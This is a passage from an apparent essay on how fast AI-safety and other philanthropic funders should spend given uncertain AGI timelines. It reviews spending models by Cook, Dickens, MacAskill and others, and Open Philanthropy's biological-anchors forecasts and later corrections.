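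Both rates are still above 3 percent but far below 35 percent. Cook warned that he had used few samples. He also allowed for a fire alarm and thought the rates would probably be higher without one.

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) then used the model to estimate the value of a better forecast. He compared a timeline with a median of 2027 to the Metaculus forecast at the time, which had a median of 2039. At medium difficulty, a funder who is nearly certain of the later timeline, but becomes convinced of the earlier one and changes its spending schedule to match, improves its discounted chance of success by 35 to 40 percent. Switching from the earlier timeline to the later one improves it by about 20 percent.

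In the hard case the order reverses, and the worst mistake is being wrongly confident in short timelines. Revising the spending schedule gained little or nothing when the funder's probability for the short timeline moved by less than ten percentage points, so a funder need not rewrite its budget after every new forecast.

Donors to global health and animal welfare can use the same method. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* divides their options into slow and fast interventions. Slow ones, such as education, have benefits that continue for years unless AGI cuts them short, while fast ones, such as pain relief, have immediate benefits. In the paper's example, the best fast intervention does five times as much good as the best slow one in the first year but only a quarter as much in the long run. Moving the median forecast for AGI from 2040 to 2030 shifts money towards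 fast interventions, so the forecast affects what these donors fund as well as when they fund it.

### A rule for a single donor

In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) tries to work out how fast to spend down his own donor-advised fund. He had put much of the money from a technology start-up into the fund, which might contain most of what he will ever give. He assumes that his money stops mattering at the singularity, by which he means roughly the arrival of AGI and the upheaval that follows.

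If he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then. Early gifts can have compounding effects and late gifts benefit from better information. As he is unsure which matters more, he spreads them evenly. To handle uncertainty about the date, he divides the money among the possible dates in proportion to their probability and spends each portion evenly up to its own date. In symbols, the share of his starting wealth to give in year T is

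**gift(T) = p(T)/T + p(T + 1)/(T + 1) + p(T + 2)/(T + 2) + …**

where p(t) is the probability that the singularity comes in year t.

In his example, the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or in ten. He spends half the money at 20 percent a year and the other half at 10 percent, which comes to 15 percent of his starting wealth in each of the first five years. If the singularity has not come by then, he spends 5 percent in each of the next five. If it comes in year five, a quarter of the money is unspent.

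For a more realistic forecast, Dickens uses a seven-year median with two distributions, the log-normal from his earlier model and a Pareto. The Pareto gives more probability to very long waits, and his version rules out AGI in the first three years. Under both, annual giving starts at around 20 percent of the starting wealth and then declines, more steeply with the Pareto. If he were certain that AGI would arrive in seven years, he would give 14 percent a year. Uncertainty raises initial giving because a chance that AGI arrives in three years raises the average giving rate more than an equal chance that it arrives in 20 years lowers it.

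Dickens advises recalculating before each donation, since the passing of another year without AGI is itself information. But recalculating changes the plan even when nothing new has happened. In the two-date example, the odds between five and ten years stay even throughout the first five years, and yet the gifts drift apart:

| Year | Original plan | Recalculated every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15.0% |
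| 2 | 15% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 15% | 16.0% |
| 4 | 15% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 15% | 21.3% |
| 6 to 10 | 5% a year | 3.0% a year |

By the end of year five, the donor who recalculates has given 85 percent of the money, compared with 75 percent under the original plan. The money set aside for the five-year case runs down faster than the money for the ten-year case. Each recalculation pools what remains and splits it in half again, which moves money from the ten-year case to the five-year case. A donor can keep to the original plan by recalculating only when the forecast changes.

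The basic rule doesn't have this flaw. With logarithmic returns, no investment return and no other discounting, the donor spends 13.3 percent a year for five years and then 6.7 percent a year, and recalculating each year gives the same answer. Dickens's rule is somewhat faster because he did not derive it from any estimate of what a grant achieves.

Dickens also leaves out investment returns. One reader considered this a serious omission, given how well funds that bet on AI had done, and suggested returns of 50 to 100 percent a year. Dickens replied that a normal 5 percent return would barely change the results and that a few years of spectacular returns are not evidence that such returns will continue.

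### Why the models disagree

| | Dickens, 2021 model | Cook and Corlouer | Dickens, 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is spending | All AI safety donors | All AI safety donors | One donor |
| Value of money after AGI | Logarithm of what is left | None | None |
| Growth of capital | Chosen by the user | 20% a year, falling to 8.5% | None |
| Median wait for AGI | 10 years | 8 years | 7 years |
| Opening rate | 5% a year | 25–35% a year | About 20% a year |

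The percentages differ partly because they are measured differently. The 5 percent is a decade's spending divided by ten, equivalent to spending 6.7 percent of the remaining capital each year. The 20 percent is a share of the starting wealth, and the 25 to 35 percent is an average over eight years. The models also assume different waits, but shortening the wait from ten years to seven adds only about three percentage points under the basic rule with logarithmic returns.

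The assumed value of money after AGI makes a larger difference. Dickens's early draft shows this most clearly, because the spending rate fell sharply when he changed only that assumption. A funder who expects to have other uses for money after AGI has reason to accept a rate near his, while one who expects none has reason to use the higher figures.

Cook and Corlouer also treat leftover money as worthless, but their recommended spending rate is still at least twice that of the basic rule. With a median AGI timeline of eight years, their 2 percent discount rate and their returns to research, the basic rule gives a rate of about 12 percent a year if capital grows at 8.5 percent, and about 7 percent if it grows at 20 percent. The difference probably comes mostly from their S-shaped curve, since a rich funder gains by moving up the curve quickly, and from the rising price of influence. This would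 also explain why faster growth raises spending in their model but lowers it under the basic rule. Cook set both the curve and the price by judgement, and when he allowed for error in these and the other inputs, the recommended rate until 2030 fell to about 8 percent.

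## Reasons to hold money back when AGI seems near

In nearly all the cases these models cover, the best spending rate is higher when AGI is nearer. But William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, has given large funders reasons to spend more slowly than their timelines suggest. Some of these reasons concern leverage, and others concern how useful money will be after AGI.

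### Leverage on short and long timelines

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare three dates by which AI might do all the research that improves AI: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI.) They set aside how likely each date is and ask how much the same effort would achieve in each case. For work that tries to stop AI systems from seizing control of the world, they multiply two quantities:

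**value of the work = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without takeover**

The usual case for prioritizing short timelines concerns only reducing risk. If AI research is fully automated by 2027, few governments or philanthropists will have started working on the problem, so each extra researcher matters more. The risk is also probably higher, because a rapid jump in ability leaves people less time to react and makes it harder to use weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones.

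Longer timelines give resources and knowledge more time to grow. MacAskill and Taylor put the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 percent a year, and at those rates its resources would grow two- to sixfold in eight more years. Researchers have analysed some of the dangers, such as AI-assisted coups, in depth only in the last few years.

MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the value of a future without takeover as the chance that it would come close to the best possible future. To get this figure, they multiplied their estimates of the chances that humanity would avoid an extreme concentration of power, avoid other catastrophes, put people with good enough values in charge, and reason well from there.

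| AI research fully automated by | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's inputs for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16.) The risk that a handful of people take power is the main factor lowering the 2027 figures, while the 2045 figures are lowered mainly by the greater chance that China or another authoritarian state leads. By these estimates, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2045 case would do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

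They think well-informed people who can start work immediately may well manage that. They doubt that funders can, because good uses for tens of billions of dollars are hard to find in so little time. They therefore advise funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035. For work that improves the future in other ways, they tentatively favour 2045, since humanity is then more likely to have avoided a takeover.

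The estimates are too unstable to base a budget on. Taylor gives a 57 percent chance that people with good enough values end up in charge in the 2027 case, while MacAskill gives 16 percent. They admit that they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. Their argument about how much money can be absorbed is stronger, but it depends on the size of the fund. A donor with $50 million has much less trouble finding good grants before 2028 than one with $20 billion.

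Focusing on 2035 also doesn't mean waiting until then to spend. The work they think suits later dates includes outreach to students and building a field of AI safety in China. Both take years to produce results, so a funder who wants those results by 2035 has to start funding the work now. The argument affects what a funder supports at least as much as how fast it spends.

A post in the newsletter Multiplier favors prioritizing short timelines. It starts from AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, some of which will come after AGI. Compared with effort in worlds where those decisions fall between 2029 and 2036, it counts effort as three times as valuable in worlds where they fall earlier and a third as valuable in worlds where they fall later.

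| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after weighting by leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

In the post's career example, a two-year master's degree that makes someone 40 percent more effective is worth taking under the unweighted shares but not under the weighted ones, because the student would miss 2027 and 2028.

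If returns are logarithmic and grants take effect in the period when the funder makes them, the shares in the table are also the best shares of a fund's current capital to assign to each period. The weighting therefore raises spending before 2029 from 15 to 44 percent of the fund. If effort before 2029 were instead half as valuable as effort in the middle periods, as a very large funder might conclude from MacAskill and Taylor, the share would be 11 percent, a quarter as much. Nobody has measured the relative value of early effort. Multiplier presents its weights as tentative, having adapted them from answers to a slightly different question in an internal Open Philanthropy survey from 2024.

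### Saving for the intelligence explosion

MacAskill's more radical proposal is that philanthropists should spend most of their money while AI is speeding up research, instead of before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that such AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson made the case for saving money for that period in a July 2026 Forethought podcast, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*

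They expect a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously to earn very high investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original stake, because the market does not seem to have priced in transformative AI. They also think donors could still spend money usefully after AGI arrives. Charities now grow slowly because they have to find, hire and train people. If AI can fully replace human workers, a donor could buy as much research as the money allows, for example on defences against engineered pandemics or on the inner workings of AI systems. Donors who adapt faster than large institutions might also find bargains while prices are changing.

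This contradicts the assumption in most spending models that money is worthless after AGI. Relaxing that assumption alone sharply cut the basic rule's spending rate, and MacAskill and Davidson also add much higher investment returns.

The case for saving depends heavily on the size of those returns. Suppose there is an even chance that saved money will be useless, whether because AI has taken over, the state has seized the money or nobody needs it any more. If the money grows tenfold, saving is better if each dollar spent later does more than 20 percent as much good as a dollar spent today. If it grows a hundredfold, the threshold falls to 2 percent. With an ordinary return of 5 percent a year for four years, each later dollar would have to do about 65 percent more good than a dollar today for saving to break even.

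MacAskill would still have donors fund the good opportunities that exist now, which he puts at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Beyond those, rather than make ordinary grants or simply invest, he often prefers to spend on things that will let a donor give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. Training grantmakers or testing ways to buy and supervise AI research would presumably count as such spending.

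The podcast also discusses several objections to waiting. New money may crowd out the donor's own, rapid spending may attract grifters, and a donor's values may drift while the money is invested. One remedy the speakers discuss for this drift is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, who can give away everything without using up the best grants available now. MacAskill worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning from one real project after another, which AI labour cannot speed up.

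Carol N (2026) replied a week later for the funding platform Manifund in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. The reply says a draft by MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5 percent of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund's figure was 30 to 50 percent. Ignoring investment returns, the draft's figure is about 1.5 percent of the remaining money a year and Manifund's is 10 to 18 percent. A US private foundation could not legally follow the draft, because the 5 percent payout rule would require it to give roughly three times as much even if its assets did not grow. A donor could give that slowly only with money held outside a foundation.

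The reply argues that other donors' AI wealth will grow just as fast, so a dollar given today makes up a larger share of the field's funding than it would later. MacAskill prefers spending that builds later capacity, and the reply points out that ordinary grants do much the same thing. New organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and donors need practice. The more they give now, the more results they can evaluate before the sums become enormous. This is the most persuasive part of the reply, and it uses MacAskill's own concern about real-world learning to argue against his position.

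Carol N is less convincing on where the extra money should go. The reply's suggestions include the 2026 US elections (projected to absorb $20 billion), $100 million for Manifund's own regranting programme and, jokingly, buying Hampshire College. Charitable foundations are not allowed to fund election campaigns, and the other examples show that a donor can spend hundreds of millions quickly, but not that the money would do much good.

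The reply also objects that handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend) looks a lot like letting AI take over. MacAskill's earlier work with Moorhouse lends this some support, since they argue that people cannot leave every challenge of an intelligence explosion to later AI systems.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was harsher, calling MacAskill's position "bonkers" in a passage that a commenter quotes below the reply. He argues that by the time the investments pay off, either humanity will already have lost, or it will be winning and funding will be abundant. Carol N replied that the disagreement came from a difference in values. MacAskill thinks that the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so steering towards the best ones may be worth more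 than preventing extinction. Saving suits that goal better because a donor may see more clearly what to steer once the intelligence explosion has begun. The case for saving is much weaker for a funder who mainly wants to prevent a takeover.

### AI shares as a hedge

The returns that MacAskill and Davidson hope for would come from investments in AI. Shares in the leading AI companies should do best if AGI comes soon. MacAskill and Taylor note that if it comes late, a slump may have cut the shares' value or newer companies may have overtaken today's leaders. A funder who owns these shares would therefore have more money if AGI arrives early. Investors call it mission hedging when they deliberately invest to have more money when their cause most needs it.

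Whether holding AI shares helps depends on how much good a dollar does if AGI comes soon compared with if it comes late. Suppose the two are equally likely. $100 of ordinary shares becomes $125 either way, while $100 of AI shares becomes $220 if AGI comes soon and $30 if it comes late. Both investments average $125. If a dollar does twice as much good in the early case as in the late one, holding AI shares does about 25 percent more good on average than holding ordinary shares. If it does half as much good, holding AI shares does about 25 percent less.

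MacAskill and Taylor's analysis of leverage gives reason to fear the lower figure. In their 2027 case, AI safety donors are fairly rich from their AI investments but probably can't spend most of the money effectively in time. MacAskill and Taylor also expect only a short period in which people can use human-level AI before something far more capable arrives. Saving for the intelligence explosion works only if that period is long enough for donors to buy a lot of research, so it suits a slower transition, which they think is more likely on longer timelines. But AI shares bought today may do worse on those timelines.

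The argument for selling AI shares to give now also starts from the link between share prices and when AGI is expected. If a donor's shares have risen tenfold because AGI is a year away, the donor has plenty of money, but grantees have very little time to use it. If AGI is far off, the shares were probably a worse investment than they looked. If the shares are in a single private company, the donor may also be unable to sell them when a good grant comes along. A donor who does sell them can keep some of the hedge by buying shares in listed chipmakers and technology companies.

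The faster grants lose value, the faster the shares must grow to be worth keeping. If a dollar given this year does as much good as $1.50 given to the same project next year, a donor should wait only if they expect a return above 50 percent. If they also expect to learn enough by then to choose grants that do 25 percent more good per dollar, a return above 20 percent is enough. Some AI investments have returned this much, but a donor who counts on such returns has to believe that other investors still underestimate AI.

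The case for giving now can extend beyond selling assets to borrowing. MacAskill's earlier paper, *When should an effective altruist donate*, pointed out that strong arguments for donating now might also be arguments for borrowing to donate more, at least at a low interest rate. Many people find that fanatical, but a donor who is sure that money will be useless in five years, and who holds valuable shares they can't yet sell, should at least consider borrowing against them. If they would refuse at any interest rate, they probably expect money to still be worth something later.

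### What a wrong timeline costs

Suppose a funder has capital of 100 that earns 5 percent a year. The benefit of each year's grants is the square root of the amount spent, so quadrupling a year's spending doubles the benefit, and any money left when AGI arrives is worthless. The funder can spend 23.1 a year for five years or 8.0 a year for 20. The table shows the total benefit by the time AGI arrives, both under these assumptions and with linear returns, where every dollar does the same amount of good.

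| Plan | AGI at year 5 | AGI at year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year plan, square-root returns | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 20-year plan, square-root returns | 14.2 | 56.7 |
| Five-year plan, linear returns | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 20-year plan, linear returns | 40.1 | 160.5 |

With square-root returns, choosing the 20-year plan when AGI comes early costs 10, while choosing the five-year plan when AGI comes late costs 33. If p is the probability of the early date, and the late date is the only alternative, the five-year plan is better when

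24.0 > 14.2p + 56.7(1 − p)

which requires p to be above about 77 percent. A funder who thinks AGI in five years is twice as likely as AGI in 20 should still choose the slower plan. With linear returns, concentrating the money wastes none of it, and the five-year plan wins once p is above about 37 percent.

The 77 percent threshold applies if a given benefit is equally valuable whenever AGI arrives. The threshold falls to 52 percent if the benefit is worth three times as much in the early case, and rises to 83 percent if it is worth one and a half times as much in the late case.

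The comparison is even more sensitive to the value of leftover money. If AGI comes at year five, the 20-year plan still has 83 units of capital. If the funder could usefully spend all of it over one more year, with the same square-root returns, the plan's total benefit would reach 23.3, almost as much as the five-year plan's. The five-year plan would then be better only if the probability of AGI at year five were above about 98 percent. MacAskill's claim that money stays useful after AGI therefore affects the choice more than any plausible adjustment to the forecast.

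Two dates are a crude substitute for a full timeline. If AGI comes in year nine or later, the 20-year plan is already ahead. The example also leaves out that early grants build organisations that make later grants more useful, which would favour faster spending.

A funder can also mix the two plans. At 77 percent confidence in the early date, each plan yields an average of 24.0, but spending 18.4 a year for five years and 2.5 a year for the next 15 yields 27.0. With square-root returns, a funder who is not certain of the early date should always keep something back, because the first dollars granted in a year without other funding do so much good.

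The comparison changes again if the funder revises its plan every year. Suppose it always believes that AGI is five years away and makes a new five-year plan each January. It then spends 23.1 percent of its remaining money each year and never runs out completely. The benefit is 19.9 if AGI comes at year five and 43.7 if it comes at year 20. This funder does better than the 20-year plan whenever the early date is more than about 69 percent likely, rather than 77 percent. Even if AGI comes at year 20, after 15 years of wrong forecasts, the funder loses much less benefit by revising its mistaken plan every year than by carrying it out in full.

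If the funder learns the true date along the way and spreads its remaining money evenly until that date, its initial plan matters even less.

| When the funder learns the date | Started with the five-year plan, AGI at year 20 | Started with the 20-year plan, AGI at year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 56.7 | 24.0 |
| After 1 year | 54.3 | 23.8 |
| After 3 years | 47.6 | 22.4 |
| After 4 years | 42.0 | 20.9 |
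| Too late to change | 24.0 | 14.2 |

A funder who expects to learn within a year when AGI will arrive has more reason to start slowly, because it can spend saved money later but cannot recover grants. Starting with the five-year plan is then better only if the funder is more than about 90 percent confident in the early date, although choosing the wrong plan loses at most 4 percent of the achievable benefit.

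These results assume that grantees can use a sudden increase in funding. The funder who starts slowly and learns after one year that AGI is four years away has to raise its grants from 8 to 27 a year. If the news comes after four years, it has to spend 91 in the last year, more than eleven times its previous budget. Holding money back is only worthwhile if someone can use it well at short notice, as with the reserve for a fire alarm in Cook and Corlouer's model.

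## The forecasts Open Philanthropy produced

In 2016 Open Philanthropy made the risks from advanced AI one of its main priorities, based on a forecast by Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organisation. He wrote that year that there was more than a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

A 10 percent chance may justify entering a neglected field, but it is little help in deciding how fast to spend. Spread evenly over 20 years, it is a hazard of about 0.5 percent a year, which would raise the spending rate by half a percentage point under the basic rule with logarithmic returns. Karnofsky had also given the 10 percent only as a minimum. Open Philanthropy needed a full probability distribution to set a pace, and its researchers spent several years trying to produce one.

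### Who asked for the main report

According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Open Philanthropy asked its senior researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020. She explains in a footnote to *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) that she gave a separate probability for 2036 to check Karnofsky's claim.

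Cotra released the report in September 2020 after an internal review. In the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020), she asked readers not to share it too widely because its conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". The model was a program that let readers replace her numbers with their own. Two further reviews, by Jennifer Lin and by Open Philanthropy's David Roodman, appeared in late 2022.

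In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an AXRP podcast interview, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now.

### The anchors

The report asks when a developer will be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative AI model. Cotra measured computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. Nobody knew how many FLOP such a model would need, so she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into producing it. That question has several reasonable answers, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives these figures for training with the methods of 2020:

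| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as a brain performs by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-like model that learns from quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same brain-like model with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same model with very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
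| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the brainpower of a nematode worm. She gave little weight to the lifetime anchor because it implied a substantial chance that models about as large as AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, would already be transformative.

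The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight, and its figure comes from multiplying three estimates. Cotra assumed that the model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. That is around ten times what the brain uses by Open Philanthropy's central estimate. The next quantity is the horizon, roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. The medium range runs from 1,000 to a million subjective seconds, and its midpoint is about 32,000, or nine hours. Finally, a commenter on Cotra's update gives the report's median requirement for training data as 22 trillion examples. Together these give

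10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10³³ FLOP

Epoch AI's figure is about four times higher, a small difference when the anchors span 13 orders of magnitude. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty. Moving from its shortest value to its longest multiplies the requirement by a billion.

### From computation to a date

Cotra projected three trends to estimate when anyone could afford that much computation. She estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this would double every 2.5 years. She expected the largest training budget to be $1 billion in 2025 and to double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years.

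The table below applies these trends to the medium-horizon anchor, using 2.5 years for algorithms and 3 percent annual growth for the US economy.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP it buys | FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³² |
| 2045 | 1 × 10²⁰ | $440 billion | 5 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

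So under this anchor, training becomes affordable in about 2045. The full model repeats the calculation for every anchor, with a probability distribution for each requirement, and takes a weighted average of the results. According to Epoch AI, this gives an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* notes that the output is, strictly, the chance that the computation will be affordable. Cotra thought the model overestimated the chance of transformative AI by early dates, because obstacles such as regulation could delay it, and underestimated the chance by later ones, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

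The report also included a conservative and an aggressive version of its forecast. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the conservative version's median as 2090, with a 2 percent chance by 2036, and the aggressive version's median as 2040, with a 45 percent chance by 2036. The best guess for 2036 was 18 percent, which supported Karnofsky's earlier claim.

Suppose a funder in 2020 had logarithmic returns, a 1 percent discount rate for reasons other than AGI, and a constant yearly chance of AGI arriving if it hadn't already. The three medians then imply spending 2.0, 3.3 and 4.5 percent of its assets a year. Even the aggressive forecast would not have justified spending more than the legal minimum for a private foundation. A funder that wanted to spend much faster needed some other reason, such as expecting its money to have more influence if AGI came early.

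### Why Cotra moved her median to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. (The 15 percent was her overall judgement in 2020, slightly below the model's output.) By her account, what she had learned and worked out in those two years was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

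Her most important reason was that she had changed her mind about what a transformative model had to do. In 2020 she pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought a system that could automate most AI research would be enough. If people alone would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, an AI that made the work go ten times as fast would cut that to one year.

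That also made the shorter horizons more plausible. Cotra had given weight to long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn difficult new skills efficiently, and training that ability would require examples that each take a long time. An AI that mostly writes code for AI research might not need that ability. She therefore added an anchor that needs less training compute, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain.

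Other changes were smaller. Her original projections ignored the possibility that profitable AI products would attract more investment in chips and research. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and on some benchmarks it had beaten forecasters' expectations. She had also underestimated, by nearly a factor of ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. With all three trends continuing, an error of that size moves an anchor's date by only two to four years.

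Cotra acknowledged pressures on her judgement in both directions. She suspected that she was updating too slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier view look unreasonable. But most of her friends believed in short timelines, which helped justify their careers, and she rarely heard from anyone that her own timelines were too short.

Based on the median alone, the revision raises the constant-hazard spending rate from 3.3 to 4.9 percent, a large change in a funder's pace. But Cotra's new forecast still left a 40 percent chance that transformative AI would come after 2050. If I apply the exact rule from earlier to both full distributions, with a hazard of 1.7 percent a year in the distant future, the rate rises only from about 2.8 to 3.6 percent.

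### What the companion reports added

Open Philanthropy's other reports either supplied an input to Cotra's model or approached the question differently. Joe Carlsmith supplied an input with his 2020 report, which compared several ways of estimating how much computation the brain performs. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He stressed that having the hardware does not mean knowing what to run on it.

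In his 2021 report on semi-informative priors, Tom Davidson deliberately ignored evidence about brains and computers and estimated the chance of AGI from how long researchers had been trying to build it. If the chance of success was one in 300 in 1956, the first year, and falls to one in 300 + n after n years of failure, then it was one in 364 in 2020. That gives about a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson also ran versions that counted researchers and computation instead of years, and settled on 8 percent by 2036. That is only about half a percent a year, so most of the urgency in Open Philanthropy's forecasts came from the evidence about computation.

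Roodman took the longest view, fitting a model of growth in 2020 to estimates of world output going back some 12,000 years. Growth has sped up over that period, and when he projected the pattern forward, output became infinite, with a median date of 2047. Since output can't actually become infinite, he took this as a sign that the economy may be unstable over the long run. His work makes a sudden acceleration look less strange, but it does not show that AI will cause one.

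Davidson returned to Cotra's framework in 2023 with a report on takeoff speeds, meaning how quickly AI goes from useful to better than people at nearly everything. His model let AI speed up the research that improves AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, says this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, criticized the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that we can learn very little about how much computation an AI will need from the amount used by a brain or by evolution, because engineers will build AI differently. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. If current methods would not succeed until the 2050s, he argued, people working on alternatives would probably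 find something better sooner, so the true date should be earlier than the model's.

Karnofsky replied that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report did not make. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, he had already conceded that the method relied on many uncertain estimates and had little track record, though he thought it the best available. He preferred to use it to bound timelines rather than pinpoint them. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on when transformative AI should arrive.

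The reply preserves the report's logic but makes its median harder to use in a budget. If 2050 is closer to a latest date than to a best guess, a funder that uses it in a spending formula will spend too slowly. But Cotra treated the results as more than a limit. She wrote in 2022 that they had been roughly close to her overall view when she finished the report, because other ways of thinking about timelines had not moved her far from them.

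Other critics looked at the inputs. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) pointed out that Cotra had put most of her effort into the computation required and relatively little into prices, algorithms and spending. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and added that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, called the model overconfident because it gave key trends fixed values instead of ranges. (Open Philanthropy itself later offered prizes for essays that challenged its views on AI.)

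Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, disagreed with many of the numbers but called the report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines. He thought people should change the report's inputs to produce their own forecasts.

### How the forecasts compare with progress since 2020

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was the weakest input, and the one she had spent the least time on. Her main source found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two to three years, reasoning that researchers can improve directly on a benchmark but not on a transformative task nobody has yet achieved. Astral Codex Ten reports that, in later measurements by Epoch AI, algorithms made computation about three times as effective every year. That halves the requirement in under eight months, so even the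 unadjusted 16-month figure would have been much too slow.

Prices and spending came out closer to Cotra's projections. Overall, according to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. (Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5 a year.) Over five years, the difference between 3.6 and 10.7 compounds to a factor of more than 200.

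GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so the medium-horizon anchor was more than 11 orders of magnitude away. Roughly calculated, growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in about 2041, and growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in about 2031. John Crox did a more careful calculation in 2025 by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, and got 2030. Both results assume that growth continues at its recent pace, but training budgets can't keep multiplying indefinitely.

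Astral Codex Ten judges that Yudkowsky's new paradigm has not appeared, but that he was right to expect earlier dates. It also notes that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's result. Its use of METR's measurements to rule out the short-horizon anchor is less convincing. METR, which tests what AI systems can do unaided, measures how long a task takes a skilled person. Cotra's horizon describes how much data a model needs during training to learn whether it is improving. A model that completes a day's work may have learned mostly from much quicker feedback, which would make the anchors that require less training compute more plausible.

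The retrospective also calls a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still had a median forecast of 2050, although under a demanding definition of AGI. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but that doesn't refute a forecast that gave only an 8 percent chance of such a change before 2030. One of the forecast's inputs was wrong, however, and correcting it moves the forecast date at least a decade earlier.

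Newer forecasts keep much of the report's structure but replace its biological comparisons. The AI Futures Project, which updated its model in August 2026, still estimates how much effective computation a given ability requires. It bases that estimate on measured performance on programming tasks, and its model now also draws on AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their work. Its timelines became slightly shorter.

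Cotra's view has moved in the same direction. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that in the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at any task done remotely from a computer.

### The researchers leave

Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith, who had written Open Philanthropy's forecasts, all left in 2025. Cotra, who had led its technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024, went to METR. Davidson went to Forethought, and Carlsmith went to the AI company Anthropic.

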